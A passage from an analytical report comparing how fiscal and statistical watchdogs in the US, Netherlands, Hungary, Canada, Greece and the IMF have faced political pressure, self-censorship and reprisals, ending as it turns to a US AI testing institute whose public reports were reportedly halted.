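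Congress questioned the CBO but did not reduce its powers. Republicans on the House Budget Committee questioned Swagel at a hearing in November 2025, and eight of them sent him further questions afterwards. The CBO published its answers two months later (Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2026)). The CBO asked Congress for $76.3 million for the 2027 financial year, an increase of 2% (Swagel (2026), in *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*). Congress was still arguing about that year's spending bills in late November.

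### Choosing the next director

A majority that dislikes a director can wait for the term to end. Keith Hall reportedly wanted to stay in 2019, but the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee chose Swagel, who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury (Roll Call's *Sources*, 2019). Declining to renew a director's term attracts much less attention than dismissing one, and the leaders of Congress may have ordinary reasons for it.

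Swagel's reappointment in 2023 needed both parties' agreement, because Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Budget Committee, called him "a fair arbiter when scoring bills" in a statement released by the House Budget Committee (2023).

In November 2026 Swagel announced that he would retire when his term ended in January. Democrats had just won control of both chambers (Los Angeles Times, *State Department sees high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress*, 2026). Tim Kaine and Boyle, the incoming chairs of the two budget committees, will recommend Swagel's successor, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026). Boyle's party, which was in the minority when he asked his question in 2025, will therefore choose the person who answers questions of that kind.

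The Congressional Budget Office and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, both work for Congress, but the president has more influence over the GAO because he nominates its head. In the same month, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. A 1980 law provides for a bipartisan congressional commission to recommend candidates first, but Steptoe found that the commission had held no formal meetings. FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reported that the White House budget office had repeatedly tried to get around the GAO. The Senate can still reject Ueland.

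### The Dutch bureau inside a ministry

On paper, the CPB is less independent than the CBO. The government founded it in 1945, and it is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Its main protection is a set of instructions that the Dutch prime minister issued in 2012 for the government's planning bureaus. The instructions bar ministers from telling the CPB which research methods to use or what to write in its reports. A cabinet could change them without new legislation.

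Laura van Geest, the CPB's former director, described an institution that contradicts ministers more freely than the OBR does. When the Dutch government set aside money for a rapid increase in defence spending, the CPB did not believe that the armed forces could recruit the people and buy the equipment in time, so it forecast a lower figure and explained why. It also challenges plans that look too cheap. If a government planned to hold spending on primary schools constant while the number of pupils rose, the CPB might point out that each teacher would end up with 20 pupils instead of 10. Voters learn much more from that than from a budget total, and the CPB can point it out without recommending that the government spend more.

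The CPB also immediately publishes any private information that the government leaks. It adopted this rule in van Geest's time, when figures it had discussed with ministers kept appearing in the press and the opposition complained that government parties had an unfair advantage. When the leaks continued, it began to publish its forecast without new measures every August, before the September budget. The Resolution Foundation's proposal for Britain is similar, and Elmendorf supported the idea, since the CBO already publishes its baseline.

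### Costing manifestos

Since 1986 the CPB has costed the election manifestos of parties that ask it to. A party has to describe each measure in detail. If it promises to "make work pay", for example, it has to say which tax it would cut, by how much and from what date. The CPB then estimates the effects of all the parties' plans on the same basis, so voters can compare them. The work takes months, which van Geest thought would make it hard to copy in Britain, where a prime minister can call an election at short notice.

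The CPB also publishes booklets called *Promising policies*, which parties can use when they write their manifestos. A party that wants more people to work can look up several tax changes and their likely effects. The CPB decides which ideas to include, though Van Geest said that it takes care to include some that suit every kind of party.

Parties also learn how to score better in the CPB's assessments. At one recent election, the CPB replaced decimals with up and down arrows to keep people from reading too much into tiny differences. Parties soon learned that a change of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to turn an arrow in their favour. Van Geest used this example to argue against traffic lights for British fiscal rules, because any threshold encourages people to aim just past it.

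Parties choose whether to have their manifestos costed, and van Geest said a good result hardly ever wins an election, though a bad one can lose it. The benefit comes after the election, because no Dutch party wins a majority alone and several have to negotiate a joint programme, which is easier if they start with comparable figures. She said the present government had reached agreement more easily than the previous one, in which only one party had had its manifesto costed. This is weak evidence, because the two coalitions differed in many other ways.

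John Grady, a British MP, suggested that this process might help explain why Dutch government debt is only about 45% of GDP, compared with about 100% in Britain. That is hard to believe, because Belgium also has coalition governments and an official planning bureau, but its debt is over 100% of GDP.

Neither van Geest nor Elmendorf wanted the OBR to cost manifestos. Elmendorf pointed out that campaign promises are rarely as precise as bills, so an official who fills in the details can change the estimate. The people van Geest consulted for her review of the OBR feared that costing manifestos would make the office look partisan.

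### How far law and customers protect them

When an MP asked what made it safe for such bodies to contradict their governments, neither witness mentioned a law. Elmendorf credited fifty years of strictly non-partisan work. Democrats chose the CBO's first director, and when she published a very negative review of proposals by President Carter, also a Democrat, members of Congress were surprised that the office really was independent. Van Geest mentioned the standing of the CPB's first director, the economist and later Nobel laureate Jan Tinbergen, and the need to explain every departure from the government's figures. The Dutch case gives the witnesses' view some support, because the CPB has so little legal protection, though former directors may overrate how much good directors matter.

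Law mattered more in the American case. The 1974 and 1985 acts gave the CBO a current-law baseline that Graham could not change by himself, so the CBO could publish a second set of figures regardless of his preference. But the law also let him choose a different baseline for the Senate's own procedure.

Having customers in both parties also protected the CBO. Merkley had a strong interest in the $3.5 trillion figure and the right to ask for it. Graham's party could not easily object to the CBO answering its opponents, since it would want the same service when it lost its majority. That soon happened. Rowland's *Nonprofit Analyst Puts $4.9T Price Tag On Democrats' First 100 Days* reported that by late November 2026 the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget had used old CBO estimates to price the Democrats' plans for their first hundred days. Reversing the Republicans' health cuts alone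 would cost $1.6 trillion through 2037. The Democrats' opponents can now cite the same estimates that Democrats used to criticize the 2025 law.

This protection depends on parties expecting to lose power eventually. A party confident of keeping its majority would have less reason to preserve an office that helps its opponents, and either chamber could remove the director with a simple vote. Van Geest thought a government was more likely to damage a fiscal institution by cutting its budget than by firing its head. People notice a firing, but an underfunded institution slowly stops doing good work and loses its reputation. Her review of the OBR therefore recommended requiring the chancellor to tell the Treasury Committee about any major cut.

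Competition between parties also does little to help warnings that neither party wants to hear. The CBO publishes a thirty-year projection every year. Elmendorf recalled that Paul Ryan, a former Republican leader in the House, had drawn attention to the long-term cost of federal programmes, but said neither party had shown much interest since.

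## Reprisals in Hungary, Canada, Greece and the United States

Hungary's government used both of the methods van Geest described in 2010. It cut off its fiscal council's money and removed the council's head within about two months. Elsewhere, heads of official bodies have faced dismissal or a criminal trial, or have left without a permanent successor. Governments seldom admit to punishing an unwelcome finding, so identifying a reprisal depends largely on whether their stated reasons are believable.

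### Hungary's Fiscal Council

In October 2008, after years of heavy borrowing, the Hungarian government could no longer rely on investors to buy its bonds and turned to the IMF and the EU for support. As part of the rescue programme, Parliament passed a Fiscal Responsibility Law that November. The law set limits on debt and spending and created a three-member Fiscal Council with its own staff. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, gives the fullest account of what happened next, though he is not a neutral source because he chaired the council and lost his post.

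The council had strong protection on paper. The president, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated a member, and Parliament elected all three unanimously. Members served nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms, and could not serve again. Other public bodies had two weeks to hand over any data the council needed, including confidential data. But Parliament set the council's budget, and a simple majority could remove a member for cause or repeal the law. Fidesz, then the main opposition party, had voted for the members but not for the law.

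The council criticised governments of both parties. When the Socialists tried to stop regular reporting of state-owned companies' losses, it objected and they gave up. In three days, its staff also costed about 300 of the 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget and found that most would break the rule against measures that increase the deficit.

Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010, revived the Socialists' proposal on state companies and passed it. That November the council complained that the new government's first draft budget did not show in enough detail how its main figures followed from its economic assumptions, as MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported. According to Kopits, the council also found the medium-term projections "grossly optimistic", because they assumed too large a boost to the economy from a new flat income tax. The warning was fairly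 moderate, since the council still expected the deficit to fall and found that the budget complied with the spending rule.

A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of what it had requested. Economists and newspapers protested at home and abroad, but the government went further and proposed disbanding the staff, changing the membership and narrowing the remit. Parliament agreed, and the original council ceased to exist by the end of the year.

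The government said it wanted to save money, and it did save some salaries. But around the same time, Parliament restricted the Constitutional Court's power over fiscal cases, immediately after the court struck down a tax on severance pay. The government also tried to remove the central bank governor, but failed because the European Central Bank objected that this would break the Maastricht Treaty. Neither step helped the budget, so Kopits's explanation, that the government would not tolerate criticism from independent bodies, is more convincing.

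The replacement council has an unpaid, part-time chair appointed by the president. The other two seats belong to the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office. Fidesz had already put its own members of parliament in the presidency and the audit office. The new council had no staff, and at first it could only give a broad opinion on the budget and recommend that Parliament pass or reject it. Mainly Macro's *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012) fairly said that the government had "effectively abolished" the old council.

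Hungary's constitution, however, now requires this council's consent to the budget. According to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*, the EU objected that the council could veto an elected parliament's budget and so allow the president to dissolve parliament. The council is presumably the only one in Chote's count that can stall a budget. It replaced a body that could analyse budgets but not block them, and it had no staff to do that analysis.

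Kopits reports that investors reacted badly to the council's end. But the same government also took over private pension funds and imposed new taxes on selected industries, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reaction was due to the council's end.

### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada created its Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2008 to give members of both chambers independent analysis of the public finances. The post had little protection at first. Its early reports put the costs of the war in Afghanistan and of buying F-35 fighters well above the government's figures. By 2011, Kopits was citing Canada as a country where the government had cut, or threatened to cut, a critical watchdog's funding and had been slow to hand over data. He also cited Sweden for pressure on funding. In such cases, he thought, a watchdog's main protection was public opinion and the financial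 markets, provided the media were paying attention.

In 2017 Parliament gave the office a stronger legal status. The officer now serves for seven years, and both the House of Commons and the Senate must approve a permanent appointment. Yves Giroux served his full term, which ended on 2 September 2025, but the government had no permanent successor ready. Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Jason Jacques, a senior official in the office, for six months (Global News, 2025), the longest anyone can hold the post without Parliament's approval. The Hill Times reported in *‘It’s not right’* that Jacques learned only 72 hours before Giroux's term ended that he would be offered the job, and that he later called for a change in the law to prevent a repeat.

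The government did not open applications for the permanent post until November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *The clock is ticking for Ottawa* (2026). Jacques's term expired on 2 March 2026 with no successor in place. The next day the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer announced in its *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it would publish no new reports and accept no new requests until someone filled the post, though staff would continue working on existing ones. The OBR, by contrast, could still publish a forecast without a chair.

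A week into the vacancy, members of parliament voted to recommend Jacques for a full seven-year term (House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Appointment of the Parliamentary Budget Officer*, 2026). The government instead nominated Annette Ryan, a public servant with more than thirty years' experience. Lewis welcomed the choice but asked why it had taken so long (*A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, 2026). When he wrote on 30 March, both chambers still had to approve her, and the vacancy had kept the office from publishing for four weeks.

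It is hard to call this a reprisal. The government had failed to line up a successor to Giroux before Jacques did anything as interim officer, which suggests neglect, and it may have had ordinary reasons to prefer Ryan. But a government that did want to silence the office would now know to let the six-month limit on an interim officer pass without appointing a successor. The limit stops a prime minister from keeping an unapproved officer in place indefinitely, but once it has passed, the office cannot publish.

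### Greece's chief statistician

In late 2009 it emerged that Greek governments had been understating their deficits. They had given false figures for money already spent, in addition to publishing over-optimistic forecasts as other eurozone governments did. European creditors demanded reliable statistics, and in August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, a new and formally independent statistics agency. The European Statistics Code of Practice also protected him by giving the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing its figures.

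In November 2010 Georgiou sent corrected deficit and debt figures for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which accepted them. The next year prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. It was based on accusations by Zoi Georganta, an academic and former member of ELSTAT's board, who said Georgiou had conspired with Eurostat to exaggerate the deficit to make a bailout easier (Greek Reporter). Over the following years he faced three kinds of accusation.

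| Accusation | What the courts did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| He inflated the 2009 deficit and cost the economy €171bn | Appeals judges cleared him twice, and the Supreme Court overturned both decisions | Appeals judges cleared him a third time in 2019 |
| He breached his duty by not putting the figures to a vote of the board | A court acquitted him in 2016, another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2018 | The Supreme Court annulled the conviction in 2026 |
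| He committed "simple slander" | Courts gave him a suspended one-year sentence in 2016 and ordered damages and a public apology in 2017 | The Supreme Court annulled the rulings against him on appeal |

Under Greek law, a true statement could count as simple slander if it damaged someone's reputation, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021). Georgiou therefore could not defend himself just by showing that his statements were true. Eighty former chief statisticians protested when the Supreme Court reversed his second acquittal on the first charge (IAOS, *80 Former Chief Statisticians Condemn Prosecution of Andreas Georgiou*, 2023).

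The breach of duty case was about who decides an official statistic. If a board had the right to vote on the deficit, a majority could have blocked a correct figure because it was embarrassing, which the Code of Practice should prevent. The Greek courts nevertheless convicted Georgiou. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he had not had a fair trial. Greece challenged the ruling in June but withdrew the challenge in July, as Amstat News (2023) reported. According to Xafa's *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), the Supreme Court then agreed to reopen the case, and in September 2025 its deputy prosecutor said that the convicting court had misread the Code and proposed annulling the conviction. The Supreme Court annulled it a year later, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di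 persecuzioni* (2026).

Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board, believes the prosecutions had a political purpose. If Georgiou had exaggerated the deficit, Greece's creditors had imposed austerity on a false pretext and Greek politicians were not to blame for the bankruptcy. Politicians in both main parties promoted versions of this story, and shortly before the 2015 election Alexis Tsipras, the future prime minister, publicly asked why ELSTAT had inflated the deficit. Politicians therefore had a motive, but this does not show that any minister told prosecutors what to do. When the EU and the IMF urged Greek governments to support Georgiou in public, the governments replied that the separation of powers prevented them from commenting on court cases.

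That is a respectable reason for not interfering in a trial, but ministers could have said the statistics were correct without discussing whether Georgiou had needed a vote. They had accepted his figures, and according to Xafa, ELSTAT still uses his methods. The prosecutions therefore didn't change the data, but they showed every later head of a Greek agency what could happen to them for publishing it. Georgiou had been out of office for eleven years by the time the Supreme Court cleared him.

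### The US commissioner of labor statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures American employment and inflation. The president needs the Senate's approval to appoint its commissioner, but can dismiss the commissioner without it. Erika McEntarfer took the job in 2024 after President Biden nominated her.

On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also removed 258,000 jobs from its estimates for May and June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump nominates senior economist as next Bureau of Labor Statistics chief*. Large revisions are a normal part of the bureau's work, though they look suspicious to people who do not expect them. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then corrects it as more answers arrive.

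Trump dismissed McEntarfer the same day, claiming that the figures were "rigged". He therefore gave a reason other than displeasure, and it would have been a good one if true, but he offered no evidence (Mutikani (2026), for Reuters). William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless" and a dangerous precedent (Fortune (2025)). The timing also counts against Trump's explanation, because nobody could have properly investigated a charge of manipulation in a few hours.

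Ten days later Trump chose E.J. Antoni to replace her. Antoni was chief economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had often criticised the bureau's data. The White House withdrew his name on 1 October because he lacked the votes in the Senate, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Pulls Antoni’s Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025) reported. Trump's next choice was Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had worked at the bureau since 2015 but was on leave at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. He promised senators that he would protect the bureau's independence. The Senate confirmed him as one of dozens of nominees in a single 51–47 vote on 7 August 2026, and he took office four days later. The bureau had been without a confirmed commissioner for just over a year.

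Matsumoto is a much more conventional choice than Antoni, but he inherited a weaker agency. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, said staff and funding cuts had "knee-capped" it (Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*). She thought whistleblowers would expose anyone who tampered with the figures, but that lost resources and Trump's attacks on the data might do more lasting damage. The administration was cutting staff at many agencies, so the bureau's losses were not necessarily a punishment. They can still make its estimates less reliable, which would give future critics of the data a better argument than Trump had.

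### Which protections held

| Country | Pressure on the body or its head | Protection that failed | Protection that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Loss of funding and staff, then replacement | Nine-year terms and a unanimous election | None for the council, though EU law saved the central bank governor |
| Canada | Funding threats and withheld data, later a vacancy | Parliament's right to approve appointments | The seven-year term, which Giroux completed |
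| Greece | Prosecution | The Code of Practice, until 2026 | Eurostat's acceptance of the figures and, much later, the human rights court |
| United States | Dismissal | Senate confirmation | The Senate's resistance to Antoni |

Protections tended to work when the government needed the agreement of someone it did not control. Hungary's council had longer terms and a broader mandate from Parliament than most, but a new majority could undo both with one vote. The central bank governor survived because his protection came from a treaty that this majority could not amend. No Greek court or minister could make Eurostat reject Georgiou's figures. The American Senate could not bring McEntarfer back, but its reluctance to confirm Antoni forced Trump to choose someone else. But outside protection can be very slow. The European court ruled more than seven years after Georgiou's term ended.

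The methods also differ in how much a government has to do in public. Hungary had to pass a law, and Trump had to sack someone and give a reason. Leaving a post vacant requires no vote or explanation, and everyone can blame slow recruitment. This makes delay the easiest method to use and the hardest to prove, so outsiders should be careful about inferring a motive from leadership changes at the US government's AI testing centre.

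None of the official bodies in these disputes had told the government which policy to adopt. McEntarfer and Georgiou suffered the harshest personal consequences, though they had only published numbers, the weakest of the four strengths of warning. These few cases suggest that avoiding comparisons and recommendations, as the OBR must, offers limited protection once a number is embarrassing enough. It may still help in ordinary times.

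### Silence that outsiders cannot observe

All four cases are known because the conflict became public, so they cannot show how often official bodies are intimidated. An official who fears for her job or her agency's budget can avoid giving a warning, and so avoid a reprisal, by choosing the more favourable of two defensible estimates, moving a finding to an appendix or never starting an awkward study.

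Suppose that ten watchdogs each conclude that their government's plans are unrealistic. In a mildly hostile climate, six publish this and governments punish two. In a much more hostile climate, none publishes, so governments punish none. Someone counting reprisals might conclude that the second group was safer. For the same reason, a decade without reprisals after a famous dismissal may mean either that governments have become more tolerant or that officials have learned to be careful.

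Kopits points out a similar problem in measuring what watchdogs achieve. A government may drop a reckless plan because it expects criticism, and the watchdog gets no credit because nobody saw the plan. A watchdog can also soften its criticism in advance, so a lack of public conflict is consistent with either an effective watchdog or a frightened one.

Comparing official forecasts with private ones, as in the eurozone studies, can reveal a bias but not whether fear caused it. Investigators usually need internal drafts and confidential interviews with staff to find self-censorship, and few governments or institutions allow outsiders such access.

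## The International Monetary Fund before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allowed such an inquiry after the financial crisis of 2008. Its Independent Evaluation Office read internal documents and interviewed staff to find out why the Fund had not warned its members. No single government controls the Fund, so its record helps show whether that independence is enough to let a body speak freely.

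Almost every country belongs to the Fund and accepts regular reviews of its economy, which the Fund calls surveillance. Fund economists visit the country, question officials and write a report, which the Fund's Executive Board then discusses. Twice a year the Fund publishes the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and financial markets. Fund staff are supposed to alert governments to risks and advise them to change policies. The Fund's remit therefore allows all four strengths of warning, whereas the OBR's allows only two.

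The directors on the Fund's Executive Board represent the member governments. Governments that contribute more money have more votes, and staff call the biggest contributors, led by the United States, the Fund's largest shareholders. The Board chooses the managing director, who runs the staff. No single government can abolish the Fund or dismiss the managing director, but the Fund's economists still work for the governments whose policies they review.

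The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers the Fund's surveillance of 39 countries and the European Union, mainly from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators compared the Fund's documents with outside research and questioned officials from member countries, Board members, current and former staff, private financial firms and other international organisations. They asked whether the Fund had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told its members about them, but did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis's date or size. They discarded interviewees' unusual claims unless they found other evidence for them, which excluded gossip but possibly some true accounts as well.

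### Reassurance for the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland

The crisis began with American mortgages. Lenders had made many subprime loans, which go to people with a high risk of not repaying, and banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors around the world. Fund economists believed these sales made the financial system safer by spreading the risk. They praised America's light regulation, and in 2007 they described its main banks as sound. Their first analysis of subprime lending appeared that July, more than six months after the problems had surfaced. Meanwhile, they urged Germany and Canada to remove obstacles to making their banks more innovative and profitable, although some of those obstacles later helped to protect the two countries.

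The Fund could have examined the American financial system in more detail under its Financial Sector Assessment Program, but participation was voluntary and the US government refused repeated requests. An assessment might not have helped much. In a February 2006 update to their British assessment, Fund staff noted that banks were borrowing more from financial markets and making more subprime loans, but they still called the banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. In 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on market borrowing, needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

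The danger in Iceland was visible in the size of its banks, which had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. Fund staff noted their size in 2007 but worried more about an overheating economy, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". One Board member objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The objection did not change the Fund's surveillance, and its Iceland team then went without a leader for about six months. In August 2008 the Fund called the banking system resilient in one report and warned in another of severe financial strain if foreign funding remained scarce. The three main banks collapsed that October.

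Fund staff were blunter with some smaller and poorer countries. They repeatedly warned Latvia about its overheating economy and vulnerable banks. They also warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market, but did not raise the same concern in Britain, even though one unit covered both countries. Staff were more willing to express concerns in Switzerland than in other large financial centres, and Swiss officials appreciated it. Independence from any one government seems to have helped the Fund much more in Latvia than in the United States.

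The Fund also had a tool for finding countries at risk, the Vulnerability Exercise, but from 2001 it used the tool only for emerging economies. As early as 2003–04, some senior staff and Board members suggested including advanced economies. According to some senior staff, the Fund left them out because telling their governments would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 staff tested a new version on data from 2006, and it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risks. The test was easy to pass because staff had designed this version after the crisis.

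### Warnings that the Fund did not adopt

In a prominent speech at a conference organised by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in August 2005, the Fund's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that people in finance had growing incentives to take risks, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to each other and cause a full-blown crisis. He considered such a crisis unlikely but very costly. The Fund put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme or its main publications. The explanation evaluators heard most often was that colleagues thought the danger improbable. Some people said that other departments had resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial issues.

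A low probability is a poor reason to ignore such a warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis that would cost 20% of GDP, and stricter regulation costing 0.5% of GDP would halve the damage. The regulation would save 10% of GDP in a crisis, or 1% on average, which is twice its cost. It would be worthwhile even though, nine times out of ten, no crisis would follow and the warning would look wrong.

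Other people at the Fund were worried too. In spring 2005 a Board member said that staff were merely describing "the calm before the storm". The next year a team of the Fund's financial experts wrote a background paper on how losses on American mortgages could spread to banks in several countries, since nobody knew exactly who now bore the risk. No one at the Fund followed it up. The Fund also proposed formal talks on financial risks among important member countries, but too few of their governments supported the idea.

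The *Global Financial Stability Report* listed many of the right dangers, but in general terms and under reassuring headlines. Many of the national officials the evaluators interviewed admitted they had time to read only the summaries of the Fund's main publications, so the people who could have acted on the warnings often did not see them.

### Failing to see and failing to say

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its shared assumptions unquestioned. Most Fund staff were macroeconomists, who study things like growth, inflation and government budgets. They believed that markets would discipline banks and that a crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely. Their standard models largely left out banks and financial markets. They thought the main danger was a sudden fall in the dollar, and largely ignored evidence of other risks.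 They also deferred to officials in rich countries, who had better data and large staffs of economists. International forecasters in Europe likewise adopted some of the bias of governments that knew more than they did.

The separation between the Fund's departments made these assumptions harder to correct. In one survey, almost half the respondents from departments responsible for countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Reviewers in other departments usually saw a draft only after its authors had settled on their conclusions.

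Before the crisis, IMF staff were about as optimistic in their confidential briefings as in their publications. As late as July 2007, they privately raised their forecast for world growth. If they had foreseen the crisis and kept quiet, the briefings should have been gloomier. Staff and managers also told the evaluators that American officials had not openly pressed them to change their findings. The IMF therefore seems to have failed to warn about the United States mainly because staff did not see the danger. This evidence is not conclusive, because staff were briefing a Board of government representatives, and a nervous economist might have been careful there too.

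Other cases provide better evidence that the Fund's staff held back criticism. In some other large advanced economies, officials pressed staff to tone down their criticism, and one economist described the final meetings of a visit as negotiations over wording. A few governments asked the Fund to replace team members, and staff throughout the organisation knew about these requests. Several senior staff thought that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". A more direct example comes from an earlier evaluation, quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF still failing to connect with member countries* (2010), in which a senior staff member said that managers had effectively told a team not to say anything the finance minister would dislike. In the summer of 2008, the Fund publicly suggested that the crisis was contained while many of its staff remained worried.

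Surveys give some idea of how common these problems were. The first three rows below come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff*, which summarises a survey by a department whose countries the crisis had hit hard. The fourth comes from a separate evaluation of the Fund's research, described in the same office's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. The last comes from an earlier survey of national officials.

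| Statement | Who answered | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| My ideas and opinions are considered and listened to | Economists in one department, October 2009 | Just under half |
| Our department is heard when the Fund reviews its policy papers and main publications | Same department | Fewer than a third |
| Country teams learn enough from each other | Same department | One-fifth |
| I felt pressure to align my conclusions with the Fund's policies and positions | Fund staff | More than half |
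| Surveillance is in the interest of the largest shareholders | Officials from large emerging economies | 86% |

None of these figures measures how many people held back a warning about the crisis. A person can feel ignored without being afraid to speak, and the department's staff answered a year after the crash, when many were probably angry about it. But the results make it hard to dismiss the interviews as the complaints of a few unhappy employees.

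The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political pressure was not a major cause of the failure, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". The exception matters because self-censorship can keep people from seeing a danger as well as from reporting it. Leaving rich countries out of the Vulnerability Exercise spared their governments embarrassment, but it also meant that nobody at the Fund saw results that might have changed their minds.

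### The defence that everyone missed it

The IMF's *Staff Response* (2011) accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. It argued that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis, so a more diverse staff might have missed it too. The people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with American or British doctorates, much like the Fund's own economists. The staff also called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". This criticism is fair, because people can consider an opposing view carefully and still reject it by mistake.

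The widespread failure of private forecasters excuses the Fund for not predicting the crisis, but not for neglecting weaknesses that other people were already discussing. By mid-2006 newspapers were reporting on their front pages that the American housing market might collapse. Unlike private forecasters, the Fund had a duty to warn its members, and it had long experience of banking crises around the world. General ignorance also cannot explain why its staff warned Ireland about property lending but did not warn Britain.

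The staff also complained that financial supervisors had refused to share data on important banks, so they could not tell whether securities were spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators gave this less weight because the Fund, without obtaining any more data, estimated in April 2008 that losses could reach $1 trillion. Better data might have revealed where the risks were, but without it, the staff could have admitted that they didn't know instead of vouching for the banks.

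The staff's best argument is that if the Fund rewards them for mentioning risks, they may list every conceivable danger and governments may stop listening. Officials already complained of long lists of risks with no priorities. A public warning can also start the panic it describes, so staff sometimes delivered sensitive messages only in private. Some officials who received these messages later admitted they couldn't remember them.

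### An evaluator that answers to the Board

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which started work in 2001, is part of the Fund but independent of the managing director and the staff, and works "at arm's length" from the Executive Board. According to the office, the Board appoints the director for one six-year term, so a director has no reappointment to seek. Under the office's terms of reference for the post, *Director, Independent Evaluation Office (IEO)*, the director chooses the work programme after consulting the Board and management. The Board reviews the programme and may request evaluations of its own. It also approves the office's budget, which management does not control. The office's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) states that this budget has not grown in real terms since 2010, and that the office may see any internal document, with very limited exceptions.

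These rules protect the evaluators from the Fund's managers better than from its Board. The Board conducts all surveillance, as the managing director pointed out in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*, and it also appoints the person who judges that work. The office has criticised the Board anyway. In 2008 it called for changes to the Board's job, as Bhatt reports in *Watchdog Releases Report on IMF Corporate governance*.

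Timing is a more serious limitation. When the Fund created the office, Board members worried that evaluators might disrupt sensitive loan negotiations, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IEO among its Peers*. The office's terms of reference therefore require it not to interfere with current operations. The office can explain years later why the Fund missed a danger, but its role is not to correct a complacent report before publication. The Board discussed the evaluation of the crisis in January 2011, more than two years after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

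Outside experts periodically review the office. Karin Lissakers, a former US representative on the Board, led the first review in 2005 and questioned the office's independence from the Fund, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015). She recommended making the office's staff more independent and following up on its recommendations more systematically. The Fund introduced regular progress reports as a result, but its management writes them alone, and they cover only recommendations that the Board has accepted.

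The fourth review emphasised the office's value in helping the Board oversee the Fund. The managing director replied that the office should keep strictly at arm's length from the Board. That argument is sound, because the Board is responsible for much of what the office evaluates, though managers may have their own reasons for not wanting a better-informed Board.

### What the Fund changed

By the time the Board discussed the 2011 evaluation, the Fund had extended its vulnerability tests to advanced economies and begun an Early Warning Exercise. It was also preparing reports on how trouble in large economies spreads. It had made financial stability assessments compulsory for the 25 most important financial centres, including the United States, which could previously decline them.

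These reforms made staff more likely to look for danger in rich countries, but did less to protect those who found it. The evaluators had asked the Fund to consider letting staff issue country reports without the Board's endorsement, which would have come close to giving them a right to publish. Neither the staff's reply nor the published summary of the Board's discussion mentions this proposal. The Board agreed to strengthen incentives for staff to speak frankly to powerful governments, though it called this exceedingly difficult for any international agency.

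The Fund had heard similar advice long before the crisis. In 1995, a report on its surveillance of Mexico found that the Fund's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. In 1999, outside evaluators urged the Board and senior managers to make clear that they would support staff who gave frank advice.

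## The US centre for AI testing and the halt to its public reports

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US government's main AI testing unit to stop publishing its assessments. The IMF's staff, by contrast, kept publishing reports in the years before the 2008 crisis, though they were too reassuring.

The unit is an AI evaluation institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Its staff might check whether a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a way around them. In a pre-deployment evaluation, staff test a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix problems or delay the release.

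### Three names in three years

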